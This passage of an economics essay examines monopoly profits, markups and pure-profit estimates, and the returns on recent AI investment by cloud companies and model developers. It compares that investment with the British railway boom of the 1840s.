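| Both | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The general rate is still 10%, but nobody with new money to invest can earn it. A new furniture firm would make 5% at best. Shares in the software firm would return no more than that, because investors who accept 5% will bid the firm's market value up to 1,200, where its annual profit of 60 is a 5% return. The gain from that rise goes to whoever owned the shares when the rivals dropped out. Most of the software firm's profit is economic rent, because at a 5% return it would stay in business for 10 a year, and the other 50 is extra.

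Here the 40 came from another firm. If the furniture firm could pass the cost on to its customers, the 40 would come out of real wages instead, and the general rate of profit would rise to 14%.

### What keeps rivals out

A 30% return normally attracts new firms, which push the price down until the extra profit is gone. The return lasts only if something keeps new firms out.

A high fixed cost combined with a low cost per extra user can keep rivals out of a market. Suppose a program costs £100 million a year to develop and £1 a year for each user. With 10 million users it costs £11 per user, and with 50 million it costs £3, so a small rival can't match a price of £4 without losing money. Two firms with 25 million users each would have costs of £5 per user. But an extra user costs only £1, so each firm gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above £1. A price war could leave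 both unable to pay for development. Such a market tends to end up with one firm, or with a few that avoid price wars.

An established firm's users can also make it harder for new firms to compete. People join the messaging service their friends already use, so a better one may fail because it starts with few users. Economists call this a network effect. Data can give an established firm a similar advantage if its service improves by learning from its users.

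Other firms control something scarce. The owner of the only factory that can make a certain chip is in much the same position as Ricardo's landlord, and can charge customers almost as much as they would lose by going without the chip. A patent creates scarcity by law, usually for about twenty years.

### Monopoly in the Marxist tradition

Marx expected fewer people to own more of the capital, but his general rate of profit depends on capital moving freely to wherever returns are highest. Several later Marxists asked what happens when capital can't move freely.

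Rudolf Hilferding, who later became Germany's finance minister, wrote *Finance Capital* (1910) when cartels backed by large banks dominated German heavy industry. He argued that a cartel's extra profit comes largely from other industries' profits, as in the two-firm example. If so, monopoly redistributes profit without stopping the overall rate from falling. Cartels may escape the fall, while the rates of unprotected firms fall further. Hilferding also described how founders profit by selling shares in a company for more than the capital invested in it. In the example, they would invest 200 and sell the shares for 1,200.

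Josef Steindl argued in *Maturity and Stagnation in American Capitalism* (1952) that big firms respond to weak demand by leaving capacity idle. Suppose a factory that cost £1,000 can make 100 chairs a year and earns £2 on each, a return of 20%. If customers want only 75 chairs at that price, a firm with many competitors may have to cut its price, but a firm with few can keep the price and sell 75, for a return of 15%. It then has no reason to build another factory, and if many firms stop building, demand weakens further. The output-capital ratio here falls by a quarter with no new machinery, so a fall in that ratio doesn't by itself prove that mechanisation caused it.

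Paul Sweezy, who had earlier criticised Marx's law, went further in *Monopoly Capital* (1966), written with the economist Paul Baran. They defined the surplus as the difference between what a society produces and what it costs to produce, and expected it to grow because large firms keep cutting their costs without cutting their prices. It then becomes difficult to find a use for the surplus. Any part that nobody spends or invests never becomes profit, just as the automated farms make no profit on unsold corn. In their account, advertising and other sales efforts use up much of the surplus.

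Goodell Ugalde (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics*, treats AI investment as another outlet for surplus. On this view, investors put money into AI because they lack profitable alternatives, and organisations buy it partly to look modern. This explanation is more convincing if AI does little for productivity. If AI cuts costs, investment in it absorbs surplus while the data centres are being built but adds to it afterwards, which makes the original problem worse.

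### Markups and superstar firms

If market power has been holding up profits, prices should have risen relative to costs. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, looked for this in the accounts of American companies listed on the stock market between 1955 and 2016. They estimated each firm's markup, which is the price of its product relative to the cost of making one more unit. Firms don't publish that cost, so the estimate relies on a formula:

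price / cost of one more unit = (rise in output from 1% more inputs) / (share of revenue spent on those inputs)

The inputs are those a firm can easily vary, such as materials. Suppose 1% more of them raises output by 0.85%. With no market power, the firm would spend 85% of its revenue on them. If it spends only 70%, dividing 0.85 by 0.70 gives 1.21, a markup of 21%. If it spends 53%, the markup is 60%.

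The average markup, weighted by firm size, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because firms with already high markups raised them further and because customers moved to those firms.

The main objection is that higher markups may only be covering higher overheads. Suppose a firm with sales of £100 spends £70 on production and £25 on overheads (research, marketing and management). After automating production, it spends £53 on production and £42 on overheads. Its measured markup rises from 21% to 60%, but its profit is still £5. De Loecker and colleagues found that overheads did rise, from 15% to 21% of total costs. But they also found that profit after all costs, including capital, rose from about 1% of sales to 8%, so overheads can't explain all of the rise in markups. The profit figure is less dramatic than the markups but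 is better evidence of market power. It still depends on estimates of the cost of capital, and it covers only listed firms, which employed 29% of American private-sector workers in 2000.

David Autor and his co-authors emphasised the same shift towards large firms in a 2020 paper on "superstar" firms, and linked it to labour's falling share of income. Suppose ordinary firms pay out 70% of their income in wages and superstars pay out 40%. If the superstars' share of total income grows from a fifth to two-fifths, labour's share falls from 64% to 58%, even though each firm still pays out the same percentage in wages.

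Superstar firms may grow because they are better at what they do. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that high concentration can reflect efficient firms winning customers, and that national concentration figures may not match any real market. De Loecker and colleagues took no position in their main paper on what caused the rise in market power. In a companion study, two of them and a co-author attributed it to both new technology and changes in market structure.

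### How much profit is more than investors need?

Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, split what owners receive into capital costs and pure profit. Capital costs are what a firm would pay in a year to rent all the capital it uses, and pure profit is whatever is left.

He illustrated this with a firm that owns offices worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. To be worth owning, the offices have to bring in 5% a year and the laptops 41%, mostly because laptops lose value quickly. Capital costs are therefore $44,000 plus $28,700, or $72,700. The firm produces $500,000 of value added and pays $360,000 in wages, which leaves $140,000 for its owners. Subtracting the capital costs leaves $67,300 of pure profit.

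Barkai did the same calculation for all American non-financial corporations from 1984 to 2014. Interest rates fell steeply over those years, and the return that capital had to earn, including depreciation, fell from 18.9% to 13.3%. Firms did not buy enough extra capital to make up for this, so capital costs fell from 32% of value added to 25%. Labour's share also fell, while pure profits rose from −5.6% of value added to 7.9%, an increase worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $14,600 per employee.

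If machines had simply replaced workers, capital costs should have taken a larger share. Barkai also found that labour's share fell most in the industries that became most concentrated. He concluded that competition had weakened.

However, pure profit can grow without any change in the rate of profit. A firm with a capital of 500 that earns 50 after depreciation has a rate of 10%. Its pure profit is 5 if investors require a 9% return, but 30 if they require 4%. Barkai's result therefore depends on whether the return investors require fell as far as interest rates did.

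In his own figures, the level of pure profits depends heavily on such choices. According to AcaWiki's summary of his 2016 draft, *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, pure profits rose from 2.2% to 15.7% of value added. The published version also counts the return that shareholders require, which is higher than the interest on bonds, so the level is much lower, but the rise is still 13.5 percentage points. It assumes that shareholders always require 5 percentage points more than the yield on ten-year government bonds, so their required return falls in step with interest rates.

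Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018) doubted that the unexplained income was mostly pure profit. Extending the calculation back to 1960, they found that this income was even higher in the 1960s and 1970s, collapsed around 1980 and then slowly recovered. It moved almost exactly opposite to interest rates. If it were monopoly profit, monopoly would have to have been at least as strong in the 1960s as in recent years, which conflicts with De Loecker and colleagues' finding that markups were flat before 1980.

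Some of the income might be a return on capital that the national accounts leave out, such as brands and staff training. But Karabarbounis and Neiman found that this would require an implausibly large stock of such capital in the 1960s. Barkai tested many versions of the same idea and found that, to explain even most of the rise, the missing capital in 2014 would have had to be much larger than all the capital in the official figures. Karabarbounis and Neiman preferred a third explanation, that firms' true cost of capital did not fall along with government bond yields.

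Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, used share prices to estimate the return that shareholders require. A share that costs 50 times its yearly dividend pays 2% a year, and if the dividend grows by 2.9% a year, the shareholder's total return is 4.9%. By this method, the required return fell by only about one percentage point between 1984–2000 and 2001–16, while the safe interest rate fell by three. If the required return had also fallen by three points, share prices should have risen far more than they did.

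The gap between the return on capital and the safe interest rate widened by 4 percentage points. The return here is before depreciation.

| | 1984–2000 | 2001–16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 |
| Market power | 3.4 | 5.6 | +2.2 |
| Reward for risk | 3.2 | 5.2 | +2.1 |
| Whole gap | 11.2 | 15.2 | +4.0 |

(The changes don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Accounting for risk, Farhi and Gourio estimated that the average markup rose by 6.7 percentage points. When they left out risk as a test, the markup rose by 16.6 points, and pure profits grew by nearly 11% of output instead of 5.5%. Leaving out risk also implied infinite share prices, because dividends would have grown faster than the return investors required. Allowing for unmeasured capital further reduced the estimated role of market power.

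Barkai, by contrast, cites studies in which the reward for risk was flat or falling. But if those studies are right, something else must explain why share prices rose so little. Market power probably did raise American profits after the 1980s, by perhaps half as much as in the calculation that ignores risk.

### Why unequal returns concentrate wealth

Wealth can concentrate among a few owners even without monopoly. Suppose a thousand families start with £100,000 each, and in every decade luck alone decides which half double their money and which half earn nothing. The average return is 50% a decade, or about 4% a year. After three decades, the luckiest eighth of the families have £800,000 each and own about 30% of all the wealth, while the unluckiest eighth still have £100,000 each. If every family had earned the average return, each would have £337,500.

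Wealth concentrates faster if skill, inside knowledge or access to better investments helps the same people earn high returns repeatedly. Moll and colleagues cite an estimate that individual investors' yearly returns typically differ from the average by 8.6 percentage points. About three-quarters of this variation is luck, and the rest reflects lasting differences between people.

In Moll and colleagues' model of automation, the important quantity is the return gap, the amount by which investors' returns exceed the return at which savers' wealth would just keep pace with the economy. In the Ramsey model, people keep saving until the gap closes. Moll and colleagues assume that fortunes also disappear, for instance when heirs spend them, so capital never becomes plentiful enough to close the gap. In their model, automation raises the demand for capital and widens the gap permanently.

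By one estimate, the return on the wealth of America's richest 1% has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since the 1980s. The gap between that return and economic growth has widened by between 1.5 and 3.5 points, because growth also slowed. Borrowing explains part of the rise in returns. Counting the debts of the firms they own, the richest investors hold about $130 of business capital for every $100 of their own money. If capital earns 8% and loans cost 3%, they make 9.5% on their own money. If loans cost nothing, they make 10.4%. Falling interest rates therefore helped the rich, though they hurt people with savings accounts.

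When Moll and colleagues put the automation of routine jobs since 1980 into the model, the gap widened from 4 points to 5.2. Because the gap compounds, a fortune that survives for thirty years grows, with their figures, to 2.2 times its original size relative to the economy, instead of 1.8 times. The share of the top 1%'s income that goes to the top 0.1% rises from 35% to about 45%. That rise equals roughly 70% of the actual increase in inequality at the top.

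The result is an upper estimate of automation's effect, because Moll and colleagues assumed that automation caused the whole fall in labour's share. Higher markups would concentrate wealth in the same way in their model, and the evidence suggests that markups account for some of that fall. A larger capital share by itself adds little to the top 1%'s share of income. When Moll and colleagues held the ownership of capital fixed, a rise of one percentage point in capital's share added only 0.07 points. The top 1%'s actual share rose far more, from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012.

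### Which mechanisms are strong for AI?

The high cost of training a model is the clearest source of concentration. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and that spending on training the leading models had been tripling every year. Running a model costs little by comparison, and the same model can do tasks as different as checking computer code and planning a holiday.

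The number of firms that can survive depends on whether the market grows as fast as the cost of training. Suppose customers pay £600 million a year more than it costs to serve them, and each firm must spend £100 million a year on training to stay competitive. The market can support six firms. If the market doubles but the cost of training triples, it can support only four.

A few large firms can still compete fiercely. In September 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced better models than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under twenty months, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra warn that many digital platforms also lost money for years before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly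 profits.

Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for those platforms, since one person gains little when another starts using the same chatbot. Conversations with users help improve a model, but they aren't the main source of its quality, and a trailing firm may learn more from each extra conversation than the leader. Users' habits probably protect the leaders more. Patents do not seem to have stopped sixteen laboratories from catching up. Secrecy may matter more, because leading laboratories became much less open about their designs after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

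Control of scarce inputs is a stronger source of high returns, at least for a time. By one estimate from February 2024, Nvidia had 98% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. Korinek and Vipra expected computing power to remain a bottleneck for some years. But high returns encourage other firms to build chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft were already designing their own. Experienced researchers are scarce too, so some of the extra income goes to employees as very high salaries.

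A laboratory with a better AI model may also be able to use it to develop the next one faster, and its lead may grow with each generation. This is the mechanism most likely to produce a lasting monopoly, because rivals could not overcome it just by matching the leader's spending. They could still catch up if progress gets harder quickly enough.

Among firms that use AI, returns could become more or less concentrated. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that new technology can make it easier to start a business, but can also strengthen firms that are already large. If every furniture maker can hire the same AI designer, competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to customers, and none will earn an unusually high return.

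*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) examines what happens when machines do nearly all the work inside firms. The outcome depends on whether doubling a firm's size more than doubles its output, and a small difference decides it. If doubling the machines multiplies output by 2.14, each unit costs about 7% less, and as the market grows, one firm ends up with almost all of it. If doubling them multiplies output by only 1.87, each unit costs about 7% more, and firms stay limited in size. Human firms become hard to manage as they grow, and it is unknown whether AI would remove that limit.

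Who gets rich also depends on who owns the winning firms. Suppose ten investors each put £100 million into a different AI laboratory. After ten years, nine laboratories have failed and the tenth is worth £1.5 billion. Together the investors have made an ordinary return of about 4% a year, but the whole £1.5 billion belongs to the one who backed the tenth laboratory.

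## What AI investment has earned so far

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% of the about $250 billion they spent in all of 2024. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. This one industry combines heavy investment, rivals that quickly copy each other's AI models, and advanced chips that are scarce and therefore costly.

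### Spending and profit at the cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The table uses Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) and Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | Capital spending | Depreciation | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 65 | 29 | 129 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | 116 | 39 | 155 |
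| Alphabet, first half of 2025 | 40 | 9 | 62 |
| Alphabet, first half of 2026 | 81 | 14 | 80 |

(Microsoft's depreciation includes some other write-offs, and its capital spending leaves out equipment it leases.)

Profits were already growing before 2026. Verdict reported that Alphabet's operating profit rose from $112.4 billion in 2024 to $129 billion in 2025. Operating profit leaves out interest, tax and gains on investments. Net profit includes them, and Alphabet's was $112 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because its stakes in other companies had risen in value. In the third quarter Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on such stakes, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Roberts counted more than $160 billion of investment gains in a single quarter at the big technology companies.

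The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the money their businesses bring in minus capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Profit holds up better because a company spreads the cost of equipment over several years. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on computing infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over about six years. If that proportion applies to all of the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter, about $33 billion of equipment will reduce its profit by less than $6 billion a year.

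Comparing the rise in cloud profit with the year's spending gives a rough return on the new capital. The profit figures below are the increase in the latest quarter over the same quarter a year earlier, multiplied by four. Amazon's figures come from Amazon (2026).

| | Rise in yearly cloud profit | Capital spending over the year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, to June 2026 | $15 billion | $116 billion | 13% |
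| Amazon, to September 2026 | $26 billion | $211 billion | 12% |
| Alphabet, to September 2026 | $30 billion | about $160 billion | 19% |

These percentages depend on some strong assumptions. The calculation counts all of the extra cloud profit as a return on the new equipment, though some of it would have come from older data centres or, in Alphabet's case, from selling chip systems to other companies. This makes the return look too high. The calculation also treats all capital spending as cloud spending, though Amazon's includes robots and satellites. Some of the money only replaced old equipment, and some bought data centres that had not yet opened. These errors make the return look too low. The calculation also assumes that the companies' depreciation figures are accurate, which may be the most doubtful assumption.

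With those reservations, the new capital appears to earn about as much as the 10.7% that American nonfinancial corporations averaged in 2024, or somewhat more. It earns much less than the cloud companies' older capital. Microsoft's operating profit fell from 63% of the value of its property and equipment in June 2025 to 50% a year later, while the mass of profit rose by a fifth. (Neither percentage is a full rate of profit, because Microsoft's capital also includes software and much else.)

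Meta doesn't have a large cloud business and uses AI mainly to sell advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 26%, but its operating profit grew by only about 11%, even excluding $9.9 billion of costs from lawsuits, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026). Its AI agent, Muse, needs so much computing power that Meta expects to cut the cost of running it to less than a tenth of the current level before the agent becomes profitable.

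### Who earns the money

Users pay a model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the developer pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company buys chips. Profit margins differ greatly between these stages.

| Business | Period | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | Year to January 2025 | 62% |
| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division | Second quarter of 2026 | 41% |
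| Amazon's cloud division | Third quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| Google Cloud | Third quarter of 2026 | 36% |
| Anthropic (models) | Third quarter of 2026 | −3% |

The gap between chip companies and cloud companies is even wider relative to capital. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, so it needs few factories. In the year to January 2025, it earned an operating profit of $81 billion with about $6 billion of property and equipment. Cloud companies have to buy the chips and build data centers to house them.

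Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Yet it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing power under multi-year contracts. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit. But its margin fell from 19% to 15% even when Anthropic excluded that charge and the shares it gives to staff, so the more expensive computing power did hurt profitability.

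Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments. Customers have signed contracts for $578 billion of future business with Amazon's cloud division, as the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported from Amazon's earnings call, and for $678 billion with Microsoft. These contracts are reassuring only if the customers can pay, and some of the largest customers are AI developers whose revenue has to keep growing quickly.

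Roberts doubts the revenue figures because AI companies often multiply one good month by twelve, which ignores customers who leave. This is a fair warning about press releases, but Anthropic's figure of $17 billion covers three actual months. That works out to $68 billion a year, well above the yearly rate of $47 billion reported for the company in mid-2026.

### How imitation lowers the price of models

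The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the lowest price of using a model that did about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

Developers of open-weight models add to this pressure by publishing the files that anyone with suitable computers needs to run them. Several firms can then offer the same model, and competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A developer that charges for a closed model can ask for more only as long as its model is better. Amazon sells Chinese models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers can switch easily. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight leading models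 of similar quality within two or three years. (He has an interest in saying so, because Amazon would rather sell many models than depend on one.)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. It earns $800 million a year above its running costs while it is the best available, and $80 million a year once rivals match it. If its lead lasts 18 months, it earns $1.2 billion in that time. If its lead lasts only a year, it earns $800 million, and the developer needs another two and a half years to recover the rest of the training cost. In Marx's account, the first firm to use a new machine has the same problem, but an AI developer's next model costs several times as much as the last one.

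So far, growing demand has more than made up for lower prices. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was a little over 3% of what the same usage would have brought in at the old prices. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

Users gain whatever the developers lose on price, and competition between the businesses that use AI passes most of that gain on to their customers. Company accounts don't record this gain, so they can't show how much AI investment has earned for society.

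### How quickly chips lose value

The owner of a chip earns its yearly rental, after paying for electricity and other running costs, but loses money as the chip gets older:

return = (yearly net rental − loss of value) / price

If a chip bought for 100 earns 45 and is then worth 65, it has lost 35 in value, so the return is 10%. If it is then worth only 50, the return is −5%. The chip may work perfectly in both cases. Its value depends on what better chips cost and how much computing power people want.

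A company's accounts don't follow the market value of its chips. Suppose a company writes its chips off evenly over six years, so a chip that cost 100 adds 16.7 to costs each year. If its rental falls by a third every year as better chips appear, the accounts look like this:

| Year | Net rental | Depreciation in the accounts | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
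| 3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 16.7 | −3.3 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 16.7 | −7.8 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 16.7 | −10.7 |

Over its life the chip brings in 123 and returns about 9% a year on the money invested. But a company that doubles its purchases every year owns mostly new chips, and would report a return of about 21%. When its purchases level off, the reported return falls below 7%, even though each chip's lifetime return is the same. The cloud companies' capital spending has roughly doubled in a year, so their accounts may overstate their returns in the same way.

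The profit on AI investment depends on how long chips stay useful. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that they last two or three years, and that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers write chips off over four to six years because they use them for that long. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half.

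Nvidia's reply isn't quite enough, because a chip can be in constant use and still rent for a fraction of its original price. The prices Anthropic pays are better evidence. If computing power costs much more at short notice than under long contracts, existing chips must still be renting at good prices. This supports the companies' longer estimates for now, but it reflects a shortage that they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end. If the new capital lost an extra 10% of its value each year, the returns estimated above would fall by about ten percentage points, leaving Microsoft and Amazon with almost no return.

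### Overaccumulation, early losses or lasting profits

*Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (Timcke, 2026) describes the AI boom as a case of what Marx called overaccumulation, in which there is more capital than can earn an acceptable profit. Timcke argues that AI developers spend vast sums on chips, buildings and energy and comparatively little on wages, so the composition of capital rises. Training a leading model cost about $5 million in 2020 and $100 million in 2023. Competition then drives the price of using a model towards its running cost, which leaves nothing to pay for the training. He expects the surplus capital to take the form of idle computing power and unprofitable models until bankruptcies or mergers remove it.

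Timcke also considers the forces that Marx thought would offset the fall in the rate of profit. Poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya label data for AI companies, which keeps wage costs down, and better methods make training cheaper. He doubts that cheaper training will help much, because companies use the savings to build bigger models. This describes the industry well so far and explains why total costs keep rising, though a bigger model may also earn more.

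Timcke describes persistent operating losses among model developers, but Anthropic has since made an operating profit, in the second quarter of 2026. The boom also doesn't look much like an escape from poor returns elsewhere, since American corporations earned more on their capital in 2024 than in most years since the 1970s. If the estimated returns on new cloud capital are even roughly right, investment still adds to profit, whereas in Marx's extreme case it adds nothing. Timcke presents the rising composition of capital in AI as a hypothesis that fits the figures, not as something he has proved.

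A more ordinary explanation is that new technologies usually cost money before they make any. The companies have to pay for data centres years before customers fill them. Yicai reports that S&P Global, the credit rating agency, expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029. On this view, negative cash flow is harmless as long as demand arrives in time. Cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon and 103% at Google in a year, which suggests that demand has arrived in time so far.

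A few companies may also keep very high profits. Nvidia is the most obvious candidate, but its customers are now trying to take some of its business. Google already sells its own chip systems, and Amazon plans to sell its Trainium chips outside its own data centres by the end of 2027. Lasting profits seem more likely for companies that control their customers' data and everyday software as well as the chips, because their customers find it harder to leave.

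Each of these explanations can be true of a different part of the industry, but they imply different outcomes once the shortage of computing power ends. If the cloud companies are overbuilding, rental prices will fall faster than costs and the companies will have to write down their equipment. If the losses are only early ones, rental prices will fall too, but more customers will make up for it, as they have for Anthropic.

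### Borrowed money

The largest cloud companies used to pay for their investment out of profit, but now they also borrow. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that they were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular partly because cloud companies own shares in AI developers that spend much of their money on those companies' computing power. A setback for one developer can therefore reduce both a cloud company's sales and the value of its investments.

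Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $47 billion to $98 billion in the first half of 2026. One of its bonds is due in 2126. If its servers last six years each, Alphabet will have replaced them about sixteen times by then.

Borrowing raises an owner's return in good years, as it has for the richest Americans, but it also magnifies losses. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and the owner borrows 80 of that at 6%. If the data centre returns −5% before interest, the owner loses 5 plus 4.8 in interest, nearly half of the 20 he put in. By the end of a third such year, his 20 is gone and the lenders start to lose money too. Alphabet and Microsoft make enough from other businesses to absorb such losses, but smaller companies that own little except data centres can't.

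Some of the capital also isn't counted in the spending of the company that will use it. Meta owns only a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. An estimate of the return on AI based on Meta's own capital spending will therefore leave out most of that money.

### British railways after the 1840s

British investors did something similar with railways. Railway share prices roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and the summer of 1845, and companies rushed to build lines, often between towns that another company already served. Railway building peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income. By comparison, the four technology companies plan to spend a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026, some of it abroad. By 1850 railway shares had fallen about two-thirds from their peak, but the country had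 about 6,000 miles of railway, three times as much as in 1843.

The railways earned their owners only modest returns. According to official figures, the companies' profits were about 4.4% of their capital in 1870 and 3.4% in 1900, when safe government bonds paid around 3%. The economic historians Brian Mitchell, David Chambers and Nicholas Crafts found in 2011 that the major companies generally earned less than their cost of capital after the mid-1870s. Passengers and businesses did much better. Gary Hawke, another economic historian, estimated in 1970 that the return was 15% to 20% a year, including what railways saved their users.

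AI could likewise bring large benefits to users and modest ones to owners. But railway lines last for generations. Someone who bought a half-empty line cheaply in 1850 could wait twenty years for traffic to arrive, whereas someone who buys a half-empty data centre in 2026 will need to replace its chips within a few years. AI companies that build too much therefore have less time for demand to catch up. A glut should also end sooner, because the surplus chips become obsolete and nobody has to replace them.

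The railways also show why a few years of accounts can't establish a long-run tendency. An investor who looked at them in 1845 would have expected large profits, and one who looked in 1850 would have expected ruin, but both would have been wrong about the next half-century. The AI accounts for 2024 to 2026 are even harder to judge, because most of the equipment is new and nobody yet knows what it will earn in its fourth or fifth year. Even a settled return on AI would not reveal the general rate of profit. On Allen's figures, the British rate was roughly stable from the mid-nineteenth century until the First World War, although the railways, one of the country's largest investments, earned little.
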